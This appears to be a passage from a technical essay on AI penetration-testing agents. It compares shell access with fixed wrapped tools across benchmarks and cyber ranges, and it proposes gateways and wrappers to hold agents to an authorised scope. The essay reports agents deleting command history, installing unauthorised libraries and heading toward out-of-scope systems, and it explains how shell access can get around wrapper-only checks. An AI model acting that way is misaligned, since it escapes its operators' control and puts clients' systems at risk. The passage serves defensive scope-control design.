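This measure is lenient because it requires only one success in five trials. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each trial would count as successful on about 67% of networks (1 − 0.8⁵). Incalmo also did better on the stricter measure of success in all five trials, which it achieved on 28 networks and the shell agent achieved on none.

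Incalmo captured every target in only 9 networks and at least half the targets in 21. In some runs, the model captured one target and stopped, even though it could have queried Incalmo for more routes. The shell agent never captured more than 24% of the targets in any network.

Incalmo failed on three networks, all of which required a second scan from inside the network. The model didn't seem to account for scans giving different results from different places. The scanning task lets the model choose which host to scan from, so the failures came from the model's planning rather than a missing tool.

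### How the shell agent failed

Singer and colleagues closely read the shell agent's logs from the two networks where it had done best. They compared its actions with their own solutions and found four problems.

Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the agent's tasks did nothing to advance the attack. For instance, it tried to guess passwords or attacked services that had no weakness. On a client's network, such actions would add traffic and risk.

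Even when a task was relevant, the agent often got the commands wrong (6% to 41% of tasks). In one run, it wrote a complicated exploit for the correct weakness, but a mistake made the exploit fail. A single failure like this can keep the agent from finding weaknesses in the rest of the network, because it can't reach those machines.

The shell agent's control of compromised hosts was also fragile. Human attackers usually exploit a host once and install a program that keeps the connection open. The agent often reran the exploit for each new command, or relied on remote logins that firewalls commonly block. These methods become less reliable as the agent passes through more hosts.

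Finally, the output of earlier commands took up space in the model's context. In one run, the agent executed 108 commands and accumulated about 158,000 characters of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command. The researchers think this made it harder for the model to follow a plan.

Other systems did no better on a subset of ten networks. PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands and often tried to delete the command history on the attack machine. Caldera, an attack platform that runs prepared commands without a language model, made little progress despite its library of more than 1,000 actions, and it frequently attacked its own attack machine. A large set of tools is therefore not enough without a good way to choose among them.

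### Abstraction or restriction?

Incalmo differs from a shell in several ways, so the researchers changed parts of it and repeated the test on all ten networks or only a few.

| How the agent acted | Models | Networks where it captured a target |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each alone | 2 of 10 at best |
| Five high-level tasks | Ten models, each alone | 6 to 9 of 10 |
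| Five high-level tasks, but the model could not query the database or the possible routes | Several models, each alone | 1 to 5 fewer than with the queries |
| 19 low-level tasks, with the queries | Ten models, each alone | 0 of 10 |
| Five high-level tasks, each carried out by a model instead of ordinary code | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The fourth row matters most for scope control. In this version, the model had to choose from 19 predefined actions, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, and none of the ten models captured anything. The actions mirrored the library that ordinary code uses to carry out the five high-level tasks, so the agent had similar abilities but had to combine the small steps itself.

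Incalmo's gain came from letting the model plan at a higher level. Restriction alone doesn't explain it, because the 19-task version was also restricted and didn't work. An operator who replaces a shell with 19 narrow wrapped tools shouldn't expect Incalmo's results.

Each action in the 19-task version has a defined purpose, so it also resembles the fixed tool sets that are easiest to check for scope. It did slightly worse than the best shell agent, which captured targets in 2 of the 10 networks. But both scored so close to zero that the test can't show how much the restriction itself weakened the agent.

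The last row of the table shows that reliable code also mattered. Sonnet 3.5 still planned with the five tasks, but other instances of the same model had to carry them out with low-level commands, in at most ten steps per task. This setup failed on all three networks.

The agent still captured targets in all three networks when a model replaced only one of the five pieces of code, the one for moving to other hosts. A designer could therefore let a model improvise one kind of task and leave the others to fixed code, though that task would need the same protection as a shell.

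Incalmo worked even with a fairly weak model as its planner. The small model Claude Haiku 3.5 used Incalmo to take data from every database on the Equifax network, while the larger Sonnet 4 got only one file using a shell.

#### Tools made for the test

These results probably make the prepared tools look more effective than they are. All the networks had known weaknesses, and the agents could use existing exploits. Anthropic reports that an early version of Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 networks and partly compromised 4 others. It also says that developers built some of the tools "specifically with these research scenarios in mind" and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks.

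The shell agent had to write or find its own exploits, so the comparison also measures the value of work people did in advance. A company that repeatedly tests the same kinds of systems could benefit similarly, but the library might contain nothing useful for an unfamiliar system.

None of the networks had defenders. An installed program that keeps a connection open may be more reliable than repeated exploits, but defenders might notice it. The test does not show which method would last longer on a monitored network.

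### Incalmo is not a scope control

Singer and colleagues built Incalmo to make attacks more effective, not to keep them within limits. The operator puts the goal and details such as an address range in the prompt, and the researchers don't describe any check of targets against an authorised list.

The tool set isn't closed either, because the model submits its plans as Python functions, which can use Python's standard library as well as the five tasks. Unless the operator confines the process that runs these functions, the planner has a general-execution tool.

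Accepting only structured tool calls would close this gap. The model could no longer write loops, such as one that takes over each of the 48 databases in turn, but a task that accepts a list of hosts would do much the same job. The wrapper could then check the whole list before the attack starts.

The five tasks are otherwise well suited to scope checks. A call to move to another host has separate fields for the target and the host to attack from, so a wrapper can check both the target and the route to it.

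The code behind a high-level task needs to check every host it selects against the authorised scope, including hosts it uses only to pass data along, because checking the call doesn't cover those selections. To copy data out of the Equifax network, for example, Incalmo found a path to the attack machine and placed the files on a web server along the way, which the model hadn't chosen. If such a path led through a machine that the client had excluded, only a check inside the task's code would catch it.

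### Stronger models need less help

In 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of three agents on the Equifax network. With a shell on a Kali Linux attack machine, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched that machine's files, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took data from all 48 databases.

The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had a shell on Kali Linux. It scanned a web server, recognised its application, recalled a vulnerability from 2017 and wrote a working exploit for it. It then found login keys on the server and used them to reach the databases. It completed the simulation in 2 of 5 trials.

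Five trials give only a rough estimate. Two successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 5% to 85%. The result is still a change from Sonnet 3.5, which needed the toolkit to make any progress.

Anthropic's explanation is that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. Incalmo supplied that knowledge, and Sonnet 4.5 had much of it already. If this is right, prepared tasks help less as models improve, but an agent limited to them still can't take the actions they leave out.

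Sonnet 4.5 still benefited from the toolkit. Without it, the model made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 test networks. On the Equifax network, it ran the exploit again for each command, which Singer and colleagues consider fragile. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 "consistently outperformed" Sonnet 4 on networks from Carnegie Mellon, but that "a critical gap" remained in its ability to carry out whole attacks mostly by itself.

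### The UK institute's ranges

Later models have closed much of that gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts on four subnetworks, and the agent starts without any passwords, according to The Decoder. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

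AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

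| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
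| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All that ran to completion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All that ran to completion |

Small differences in the table mean little. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5. It later reported 3 in 10. The jump from no successes to consistent success on Zero Energy is much harder to explain by chance.

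#### Which tools the agents had

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in AISI's original evaluation on The Last Ones. The agent alternated between reasoning and acting, and it had Kali Linux's tools plus some extra ones for cyberattacks. AISI's April and May posts don't list the tools that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used, so their setup may have been different.

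The agent had extra tools, so it is difficult to attribute its success to the shell alone. A prepared tool for one difficult step could have helped the agent get through the rest of the attack.

The harness also supported long runs by allowing each one up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and by compressing the agent's history as it grew. Compression addresses the crowded context that Singer and colleagues observed, without taking the shell away. Some of Incalmo's advantages may therefore come from features that a shell agent can also have.

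The evidence of general-purpose access is clearer for Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents started on a Kali Linux machine and received only the objective of recovering a fingerprint of an administrator's password. They tested hypotheses about the services they were attacking and "built or repaired their own tools".

The attacks were slow but cheap by the standards of human testers. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Incalmo's successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15, but its networks were much easier, so the figures don't show how much time or money prepared tasks would save on Zero Energy.

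#### An easier network than intended

Several features of the test favoured the agents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which otherwise block some attacks. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines.

A mistake in the router's configuration also let the agents send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first compromising the outer ones. AISI had not intended this. It isn't clear whether the agents would have succeeded as consistently without the mistake.

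The mistake also shows a possible drawback of a fixed tool set. A developer who expected the router to work might not have included a tool for forging the source of a connection. An agent without that tool would have had to find another way in, and the client might never have learned about the faulty router, which a human tester would want to report.

The Last Ones is even easier because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell from Mythos Preview's success there whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

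### Has anyone run a recent model both ways?

Singer and colleagues tested Sonnet 4 with a shell and with Incalmo, and Anthropic did the same with Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5 needed the toolkit on five networks, but the published comparison gives scores for that model only with a shell.

AISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models in only one setup each. The results show that strong models no longer need Incalmo's five tasks to attack a network of many hosts, but not whether the same models would do better or worse with those tasks and no shell.

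Organisations still build tools for capable models. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, gave Claude predefined tools for simulating attacks on critical infrastructure, according to AFCEA. The security company Cato Networks paired two versions of GPT-5.5 with its own harness and tested them in six scenarios, CyberScoop reports. A good result from a model using such tools can't show how much the tools contributed, because the model might have succeeded without them.

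Subtracting one published result from another would not give a sound estimate of how much a fixed tool set weakens an agent. Sonnet 4 captured targets in 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time with a shell, but the tests used different models, networks, time limits and definitions of success.

A useful test would give one current model three setups: narrow wrapped tools, a few high-level tasks, and a shell. All three should include the findings database and compress old output, because otherwise an agent might do better just by keeping better records. Running the first two setups without a Python tool would show how much performance an agent loses when it is truly limited to a fixed tool set.

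*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of test networks, could be a good place to run the comparison because its software already sets up the networks, records what agents do and checks their results against evidence. Some of the networks should have weaknesses the tools' developers didn't know about. If the developers have already written an exploit for every weakness, the test will make the fixed tool set look stronger than it would be on a client's network.

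## Which tasks need code that no fixed tool set contains?

A fixed tool set covers the tasks its developers foresaw, but a client's network often contains something they did not foresee. An agent with a shell can write the missing program, while an agent limited to the fixed tools has to stop, ask a person, or wait until somebody builds a new wrapper. It is hard to say how much this limit reduces performance, because in most experiments that add or remove tools, the agent can still run its own code.

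### Where the list runs out

#### Unfamiliar protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Standard tools handle common protocols, such as those for websites and file servers, but companies also write their own protocols. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested PentestGPT v2, an agent with typed interfaces to 38 security tools, on 13 practice machines. The only machine it failed to take over ran a game service with an undocumented protocol. The agent found the service, sent it varied messages to see how it would react, and abandoned that route after three failures.

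A shell agent can write a small program that sends one message, study the reply, and revise the program until it works out the message format. An agent with no suitable tool can only report the open port. The operator could add a tool that sends any bytes to a chosen host and port. The destination would have its own field, so the wrapper could check it, but it couldn't check what the message makes the receiving machine do.

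Such a tool would also be slow, because the model has to act between messages. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six systems based on language models could intercept traffic between other machines, and none succeeded. The paper attributes this partly to the systems' inability to respond within a fraction of a second. The models were much weaker than today's, but a task like this still needs a program that reacts without waiting for the model.

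#### Flaws with no published exploit

Nobody publishes exploits for an application that only one client uses, but general tools may be enough if the flaw is a common type. For example, a tool that sends arbitrary web requests can test whether one user can open another user's records. A flaw in how a program handles memory usually requires an exploit written for that exact program. An agent with shell access can write and debug one, while an agent restricted to fixed tools can report the suspected flaw but needs a person to prove it.

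PentestGPT v2 gives some idea of what an agent can do with prepared tools. In 2025, Deng and colleagues entered it in a live competition with 13 new machines that had no public solutions. It completed all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. Deng and colleagues don't say whether the agent could also use an unrestricted shell, so the result may overstate what the prepared tools can do alone.

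#### Public exploits that need changes

A published exploit may depend on a particular software version or setting. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans attacks for cyber defence exercises. The system searches the internet for exploit code, then an agent with several terminals tries each exploit on the target machine and changes the code if necessary. The system confirms success by checking whether the agent created a file on that machine.

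A restricted agent can change only the settings that the wrapper exposes. If the exploit looks for a file in the wrong directory and the directory isn't one of those settings, the agent has to wait for a developer.

But permission to edit code doesn't guarantee success. In one web challenge with a publicly known flaw, Peng and colleagues found that agents identified the flaw but failed to build a working attack in about 57% of runs. One system solved the challenge in both of its runs because its developers had supplied a ready-made exploit, and it failed both times when the researchers removed its exploit library. For known flaws, an agent with a well-stocked tool set can therefore do better than one that has to write its own code.

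#### Output that feeds the next step

Suppose a tool returns 2,000 file names and the agent needs to request each file. A shell agent can do this with a short loop. If the restricted agent's tool accepts one name at a time, the model has to make 2,000 calls and copy every name correctly. A wrapper that accepts either a list or a saved result from an earlier call avoids this, but only for combinations the developer anticipated.

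Large outputs also cause problems. Peng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent tried every possible user number on a web page, and the session crashed because the tool returned more text than the model could take in. An agent with a shell can filter such output before reading it, though it may not do so, while a restricted agent relies on the wrapper to shorten it.

#### Tools that break

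In another run, a system called VulnBot issued the command for a program it needed but had failed to install. The operating system showed a prompt to install the program, but the harness had no way to answer it, so the run hung.

When a tool fails, a shell agent can often fix it by installing a missing library or editing a script. But Peng and colleagues found agents installing outside libraries without authorisation, and such a library could contain malicious code. A restricted agent can try another tool on its list or ask the operator to fix the broken one.

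### Which part of the interface did each test change?

Three features of an agent's tools are easy to confuse: how many tools it has, how much work each one does, and whether the agent may run code it wrote. Singer and colleagues, for instance, got very different results with five high-level tasks than with 19 low-level ones, but that comparison provides little evidence about the value of a shell.

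#### Early comparisons

*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, compared four versions of an agent. The standard version had to write down its reasoning and plan before each command. A second wrote only the command, a third used a terminal that could handle interactive programs, and a fourth added web search. Each version had three attempts per task, and only the best counted.

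Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 15% and 20% of the tasks, depending on the agent version, and GPT-4o solved between 10% and 17.5%. With the interactive terminal, Claude solved one more task than with the standard version, while GPT-4o solved three fewer. *Cybench* suggests that the extra freedom also made the agent's job more complicated. All four versions could run any Bash command, so the test doesn't show how much a ban on arbitrary commands would reduce the solve rate.

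EnIGMA, another early agent, added tools for interactive programs such as debuggers, which let a user pause a program and inspect it. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises EnIGMA's results as showing that better tool integration substantially improves performance. This supports giving an agent good tools, but not removing its shell access.

#### Plain coding agents

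Peng and colleagues ran 15 systems twice on each of 22 web challenges, with a maximum score of 130. Two of the systems, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, were ordinary coding agents with a Kali Linux terminal and a short prompt. They scored 72 and 69, more than most of the 13 purpose-built systems, the best of which scored 88. On the hard challenges, each coding agent scored only 5 of a possible 40 points.

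One of the purpose-built systems, Tinyctfer, also runs on Claude Code but makes the model test weaknesses through a Python tool instead of terminal commands. It scored lower than plain Claude Code. In one challenge, the plain agent sent a test directly and read the website's reply, which included the character that the site rejected. Tinyctfer's script recorded only that the site had blocked the test. Both agents could run any code, so the gap can't be due to a ban on code and is probably due to Tinyctfer's awkward interface.

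In the comparison of CyberStrikeAI's tool sets mentioned earlier, the system scored 58 with 115 tools, solving the challenge in 24 of 44 runs, and 55 with 30 tools, solving it in 23. With the full set, it never called the specialised tool for one of the challenges it failed. Python was available with both sets, and with the reduced set its share of calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones.

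#### Adding tools to a shell

Deng and colleagues started with a simple GPT-5.2 agent with a raw shell. It solved 54% of 104 web challenges and took over 8 of 13 single machines. With the layer of 38 typed tools, it solved 68% of the challenges and took over 9 machines. Better planning and memory then raised the results to 85% of the challenges and 12 machines.

The tool layer also included prepared sequences of steps and a searchable library of documentation, so the typed interfaces alone may not explain the gain of 14 percentage points. It is also unclear whether the raw shell remained available. Even without it, the tool list included Metasploit and a remote-login tool, and either can give the agent a shell on a compromised machine.

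Missing tools account for only some agent failures. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five earlier systems and attributed 26% of the failures to a missing tool or incorrect syntax, and 16% to misread output or missing knowledge. The other 58% were failures of planning or memory, such as forgetting a password the agent had already found.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found something similar with a benchmark that gives partial credit for intermediate steps, such as recovering a password. They gave ten models a Kali terminal, Python and filtered web search to attack ten virtual machines. The best model completed 35% of the steps on average, and the models did worst when a task required an unusual discovery. The researchers excluded models above a certain price, and results from the UK institute's ranges show that the strongest models can do far more. Still, these agents had general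 shell access, so their low scores must have had causes other than a restricted tool set.

#### What pwnkit's comparison can support

The *Shell-First Rationale* for pwnkit, an AI agent for penetration testing, makes the most direct argument for a shell. It describes how pwnkit's developers built ten structured tools, such as one for submitting a web form, and compared them with Bash.

The agent had to log in to a website, keep its session cookie, and use it to reach another user's data. With the structured tools, it failed in several attempts of more than 20 turns each. With only Bash, it succeeded on the first try in 10 turns. With both, it sometimes succeeded and took 15 to 25 turns.

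This evidence comes from a handful of attempts at one challenge. The agent passed on its first try with Bash, but an agent that succeeds only half the time would have a 50% chance of doing the same, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable the shell is. The repeated failures do show that something was wrong with the structured tools, at least for this challenge.

pwnkit's developers think the model did better with Bash because its training data contained many examples of command-line attacks. They also say that a single command could handle the login, cookies and redirects, which took four separate calls with the structured tools. If that was the main problem, a better web tool that keeps the cookie between calls might have solved the challenge without a shell. The same page credits another company's agent, which uses structured tools together with ordinary security software, with a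 score of 85% on the wider benchmark.

The comparison reasonably supports the developers' choice of interface for their own product, but it doesn't show that penetration testing in general needs a shell.

| Comparison | Number of tools | Work done by each tool | Agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench*: four versions of an agent | One version added web search | Similar | Allowed in all |
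| Peng and colleagues: CyberStrikeAI with 115 or 30 tools | Changed | Similar | Allowed in both |
| Peng and colleagues: Claude Code or Tinyctfer | Changed slightly | Changed from commands to scripts | Allowed in both |
| Deng and colleagues: raw shell, then a tool layer | Changed | Changed | Allowed at first, then unclear |
| pwnkit: Bash or ten structured tools | Changed | Changed | Allowed only with Bash |

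Only pwnkit's developers clearly stopped the agent from running its own code, and they changed the other two features at the same time, so the effect of banning such code on web and single-host tasks is still unmeasured. A simple test would be to rerun CyberStrikeAI with the same tools but without Python or any other general-execution tool.

Few papers in this field test the effect of a single feature. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that only 26% of the papers it examined included an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that a structured workflow using only a shell, files and web requests can outperform agents with added security tools. But it attributes this to the workflow together with a specialised model, so the effect of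 the tools is hard to isolate.

### Costs that benchmark scores leave out

#### Upkeep

Deng and colleagues call building tool interfaces "tedious engineering work", but they consider the returns predictable. For each of their 38 tools, they had to define the permitted inputs, convert the output into a standard form, and state what must be true before and after the tool runs. Someone also has to revise these definitions when a new version of a tool changes its options or output.

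Adding scope checks to existing exploits takes a lot of work, because a developer must record which settings of each one hold addresses. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) indexed more than 14,000 Metasploit modules, Nmap scripts and templates for the vulnerability scanner Nuclei. At ten minutes each, recording these settings would take about 2,300 hours, or more than a working year. Current language models could draft most of these records, but a person should still check them, because the scope check would not cover any address field the model missed.

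In practice, an operator will wrap a small selection and add to it over time, so it will lag behind newly published flaws, which are often the ones a client most wants tested. Tung and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier attack planners, whose developers have to add each new exploit by hand.

#### Blocked legitimate actions

A restricted agent can fail to do permitted work because the wrapper wrongly blocks an authorised target or because no tool performs the required action.

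No published study appears to measure how often fixed-rule wrappers refuse legitimate calls during a penetration test. The nearest figures are for model judges. In tests by Caldwell and colleagues, the judge that caught the most violations also refused about one in eight legitimate calls. A fixed rule should refuse fewer legitimate calls to plain addresses, though not to assets missing from its list.

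Each refusal does little harm if an operator is watching and can answer within a minute. In an overnight test, one wrong refusal early on could block all the work that depends on the refused step. The harness can reduce the damage by letting the agent queue its question and work on another part of the network until somebody answers.

#### Missed weaknesses

A missing tool may also leave a weakness undiscovered, as could have happened with the misconfigured router in the UK institute's range. A real attacker isn't limited to the operator's list. If the agent can't test an unusual service on 10.20.0.15 and the report omits this, the client may conclude that the service is safe.

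Benchmarks probably understate this risk. He et al. conclude that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate what agents can do on real systems, and that limiting an agent's actions helps mostly within narrow classes of task. A tool set that does well on a benchmark may therefore cover a much smaller share of the tasks on a client's network.

The operator can at least make the gaps in the tool set visible. The agent should be able to request a missing tool, and the final report should list these requests and every service the agent found but could not test. A human can then test those services.

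### Gains in repeatability and readable logs

Clients often pay for a second test to confirm they have fixed a weakness. If a shell agent finds nothing the second time, the fix may have worked, or the agent may have tried something else. With prepared actions, the operator can repeat the same call with the same settings and compare the results.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* provides some evidence that prepared actions make agents more consistent. Its system, CHECKMATE, combines prepared actions with a conventional planning program. Peng and colleagues say the language model only has to fill in each action's main settings. They compared CHECKMATE with two other ways of improving an agent: a searchable library of tools and a structured planning file that Claude Code kept up to date. Across 20 tasks with three runs each, CHECKMATE brought the largest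 gains in efficiency and consistency. The planner may account for much of these gains, so they can't be credited to prepared actions alone.

An operator can get some of the same benefit from a shell agent by saving each successful script and running it again after the fix. This works for confirming a particular weakness, but it doesn't make the agent's search for new ones more predictable.

Typed calls are also easier to review. Their log has separate fields for the tool, target and settings, so an operator can quickly list every action against 10.20.0.15. A shell log may show only that the agent ran a script, so the reviewer has to find the version that ran and work out what it did.

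Tinyctfer's record of a blocked test shows that a tidy log can leave out important information. The wrapper should therefore save the tool's full output alongside the summary it gives the model, so that a reviewer can see what the target sent back.

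## Can an agent keep its shell and still be held to scope?

An operator can let an agent keep its shell and still hold its direct connections to the authorised scope by checking them below the shell, in the operating system or the network. A check there covers every program, including any the agent writes later, so it can provide the complete mediation that wrappers alone cannot.

In the earlier example of an attack machine with three programs, wrapping only the scanner blocks 257 of the 771 forbidden connections. A filter that stops all traffic to the 257 forbidden addresses blocks all 771. The other 765 connections, from three programs to 255 permitted addresses, still work.

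### An offline shell with wrapped tools

The simplest design gives the agent a shell with no network access and lets only wrapped tools reach targets. Linux can start a shell in an environment without outside connections, and every program the shell starts inherits this limit. The wrapped tools run outside that environment under another user account. The agent calls them through the harness and reads their results from a shared folder.

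The agent can still use the shell to filter a long scan result, read an application's source code, or debug an exploit against a local copy of a program. The wrappers check every target, as they do with a fixed tool set.

This design is easy to set up because it needs only one machine, but the agent's own programs can't contact a target. So the agent struggles with unfamiliar protocols just as an agent with a fixed tool set does, and it needs a wrapped tool to deliver any exploit it writes.

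The shared folder can also undo the isolation. If a wrapped tool loads scripts from it, the agent can write a script offline and have the tool run it with network access. The wrappers should accept only data from the folder, such as a list of page names, not code.

### A gateway for every connection

A gateway is a machine or program that forwards traffic, and in this design it holds the scope list. For the example network, it blocks everything by default and permits traffic to 10.20.0.0/24 except the payroll host at 10.20.0.10. The agent can write its own scanners and exploits and use them on the 255 authorised addresses.

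Some coding agents already work this way. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code that controls network access through a proxy outside the sandbox. The restrictions apply to every script and program that a command starts.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gateway for coding agents in more detail. A firewall rule forces all traffic from the agent's user account through a proxy, which allows only about 205 listed domains. The proxy runs under the administrator account, so the agent can't stop or reconfigure it. It also checks the address behind each permitted domain, in case that address is on a forbidden network.

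A penetration tester couldn't use these rules unchanged, because they block all private addresses, including the entire example network. The rules also aren't reliable if the agent has administrator rights, which many attack tools need, because the agent could then delete a firewall rule on its own machine. The gateway for a penetration test should therefore be a separate machine that the agent can't administer.

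#### Where to put the gateway

An attack machine connected directly to 10.20.0.0/24 can usually reach the payroll host without going through a router, so a gateway at the edge of that network would never receive the traffic. The operator therefore has to put the attack machine on its own network, with the gateway as the only way out.

This arrangement rules out attacks that work only from the target's local network, such as some methods of intercepting traffic between neighbouring machines. If the client wants those tested, a person may have to do it.

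#### Web proxies and firewalls

A web proxy can check more than an address. *Target scope* describes rules in the Yorishiro proxy that can limit the agent to one port on a server or one section of a website. But many attacks don't use web traffic. Willison's *httpjail* describes an experimental filter that by default blocks everything except web traffic and name lookups. Behind such a filter, an agent could test a website but couldn't attack a file server or log in to a machine over SSH.

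A firewall can handle all these protocols, but an ordinary one checks mainly addresses and ports, so it can't tell apart two customers whose websites share an address. An operator who needs both kinds of check can use a firewall for all traffic and also send web requests through a proxy.

The gateway also has to control domain name lookups, because a program can use them to send data to an outside server. Shah's *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* describes a commercial testing service that filters both web traffic and lookups, and blocks every domain the customer has not listed. In one case, an agent followed an application's behaviour towards a production system, and the network layer blocked the request. This is the company's own account of a single success, and it gives no figures on how often the filter fails.

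#### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 software tasks, with and without a strict policy that limited network access, file changes and administrator rights. The policy lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. It also made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

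Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points. An agent behind a separate gateway can keep these rights, so it might lose less than an agent under the full policy. But penetration testing depends on the network much more than most programming does, and no published study appears to have measured the loss on attack tasks.

Blocked agents also tended to keep trying, hitting the network limit an average of 10.5 times in runs where they hit it at all. Each time, they saw only an ordinary error. During a penetration test, an agent could mistake such an error for a closed port or the client's own firewall, and might then waste hours looking for a way around it or report that a machine is down. The harness should therefore notify the agent when the gateway refuses a connection because the target is out of scope.

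### Separate machines for reasoning and testing

The operator can also split the agent's work between two machines. One runs the harness and holds the scope list, the keys and the logs. The other, the testing machine, has the shell and the attack tools, and only it connects to the client's network. The harness sends the model's commands to the testing machine and returns the output.

The agent can then have full control of the testing machine without being able to edit its own scope or logs. Keeping secrets off that machine also protects them. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's argument that no user, model or attacker can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it.

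The testing machine doesn't need a connection to the model's provider either. If the harness ran there, the gateway would have to permit that connection, and data could leave through it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its containment designs after failures, some of them along permitted outgoing paths.

A separate machine doesn't by itself restrict an agent to authorised targets. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent ran on a dedicated machine that sent all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN). The prompt gave the agent administrator rights, listed 12 authorised address blocks and told it to test only those. A VPN carries traffic into a network but doesn't check each destination against a scope list unless somebody adds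 a filter.

*Designing an AI-Orchestrated Framework for Penetration Testing* describes a stricter version, in which the model can only request jobs. A separate program checks each job's targets and decides whether a person has to approve the job. The job then runs on a temporary Kali Linux machine, which the system shuts down after saving the results. This adds control over techniques, but the agent no longer has a shell.

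Even this check can depend too much on the model. In the published example, the model fills in the field that marks whether a scan needs approval, and it supplies the scanner's options as a single string. The checking program should determine whether approval is needed and search the string for extra targets.

Separate machines take more work than an offline shell because the operator has to maintain two machines, a gateway and the link between them. Aikido gives every agent its own sandbox, and Shah mentions 250 agents running at once, so a large service has to automate this work. Agents without internet access also can't look up documentation or download public exploits. The operator can partly make up for this by preparing a read-only copy of useful software and documents before the test.

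### What a wrapper adds to a gateway

A gateway that checks addresses doesn't detect what the agent is trying to do to a permitted machine. A wrapper receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can also restrict which techniques the agent uses.

This matters most for fragile equipment. NeuroSploit, the harness that dos Santos developed, calculates a risk score for actions on industrial systems:

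risk = action + asset + protocol + privilege + reach.

The terms score the action, the importance of the machine, the protocol, the privileges involved and how far the damage could spread. NeuroSploit permits commands that read information from industrial equipment but forbids those that would disrupt it. An address check would treat both kinds of command the same if they went to the same machine.

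A firewall can enforce the hours of a test, but it would cut off a six-hour scan that starts an hour before the test ends. A wrapper can refuse to start that scan. It can also track which host each session belongs to.

The wrapper can also require the agent to state a purpose for each call. The stated purpose may be wrong, but a reviewer can compare it with what the tool did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that records how messages, tool calls and results depend on one another. An operator could use that record to let the agent send progress reports but block any that contain data from the client's customer database.

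#### Separate routes for sensitive machines

These limits apply only when the agent uses the wrapper. If its shell can reach the same machine, the agent can try the forbidden technique from the shell.

Aikido has a version of this problem with login portals. Its agents have to log in through a portal to reach the application they are testing, but they aren't supposed to attack the portal itself. The gateway can't block the portal, so according to Shah, Aikido relies on instructing the agents not to attack it.

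An operator could solve this by giving the wrapped tools a different network address from the shell. The gateway could then let only a wrapped login tool reach the portal. The same arrangement would work for fragile equipment, and the agent could still use its shell on sturdier machines.

### Two actions on the example network

Suppose an agent has a shell and a set of wrapped tools, and a gateway checks the traffic from both. The client permits password attempts from 9:00 to 17:00, with at most five per account.

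At 14:00, the agent calls the login tool to try a password on 10.20.0.15. The wrapper confirms that the address is in scope, that the client permits the technique at this hour, and that the account has had only one earlier attempt. It records the agent's stated purpose and starts the tool. The address is also on the gateway's list, so the gateway forwards the traffic.

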